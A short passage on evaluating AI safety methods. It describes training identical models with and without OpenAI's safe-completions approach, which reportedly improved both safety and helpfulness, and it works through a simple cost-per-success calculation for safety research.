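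The best evidence of a method's effect comes from training otherwise identical models with and without it. OpenAI did this with safe-completions and found that it improved both safety and helpfulness. The method trains a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of just complying or refusing. To calculate safety per dollar, a company would also have to record what each method cost, including the ones that failed. If each project costs $1 million and only one in five works, each success costs $5 million on average.
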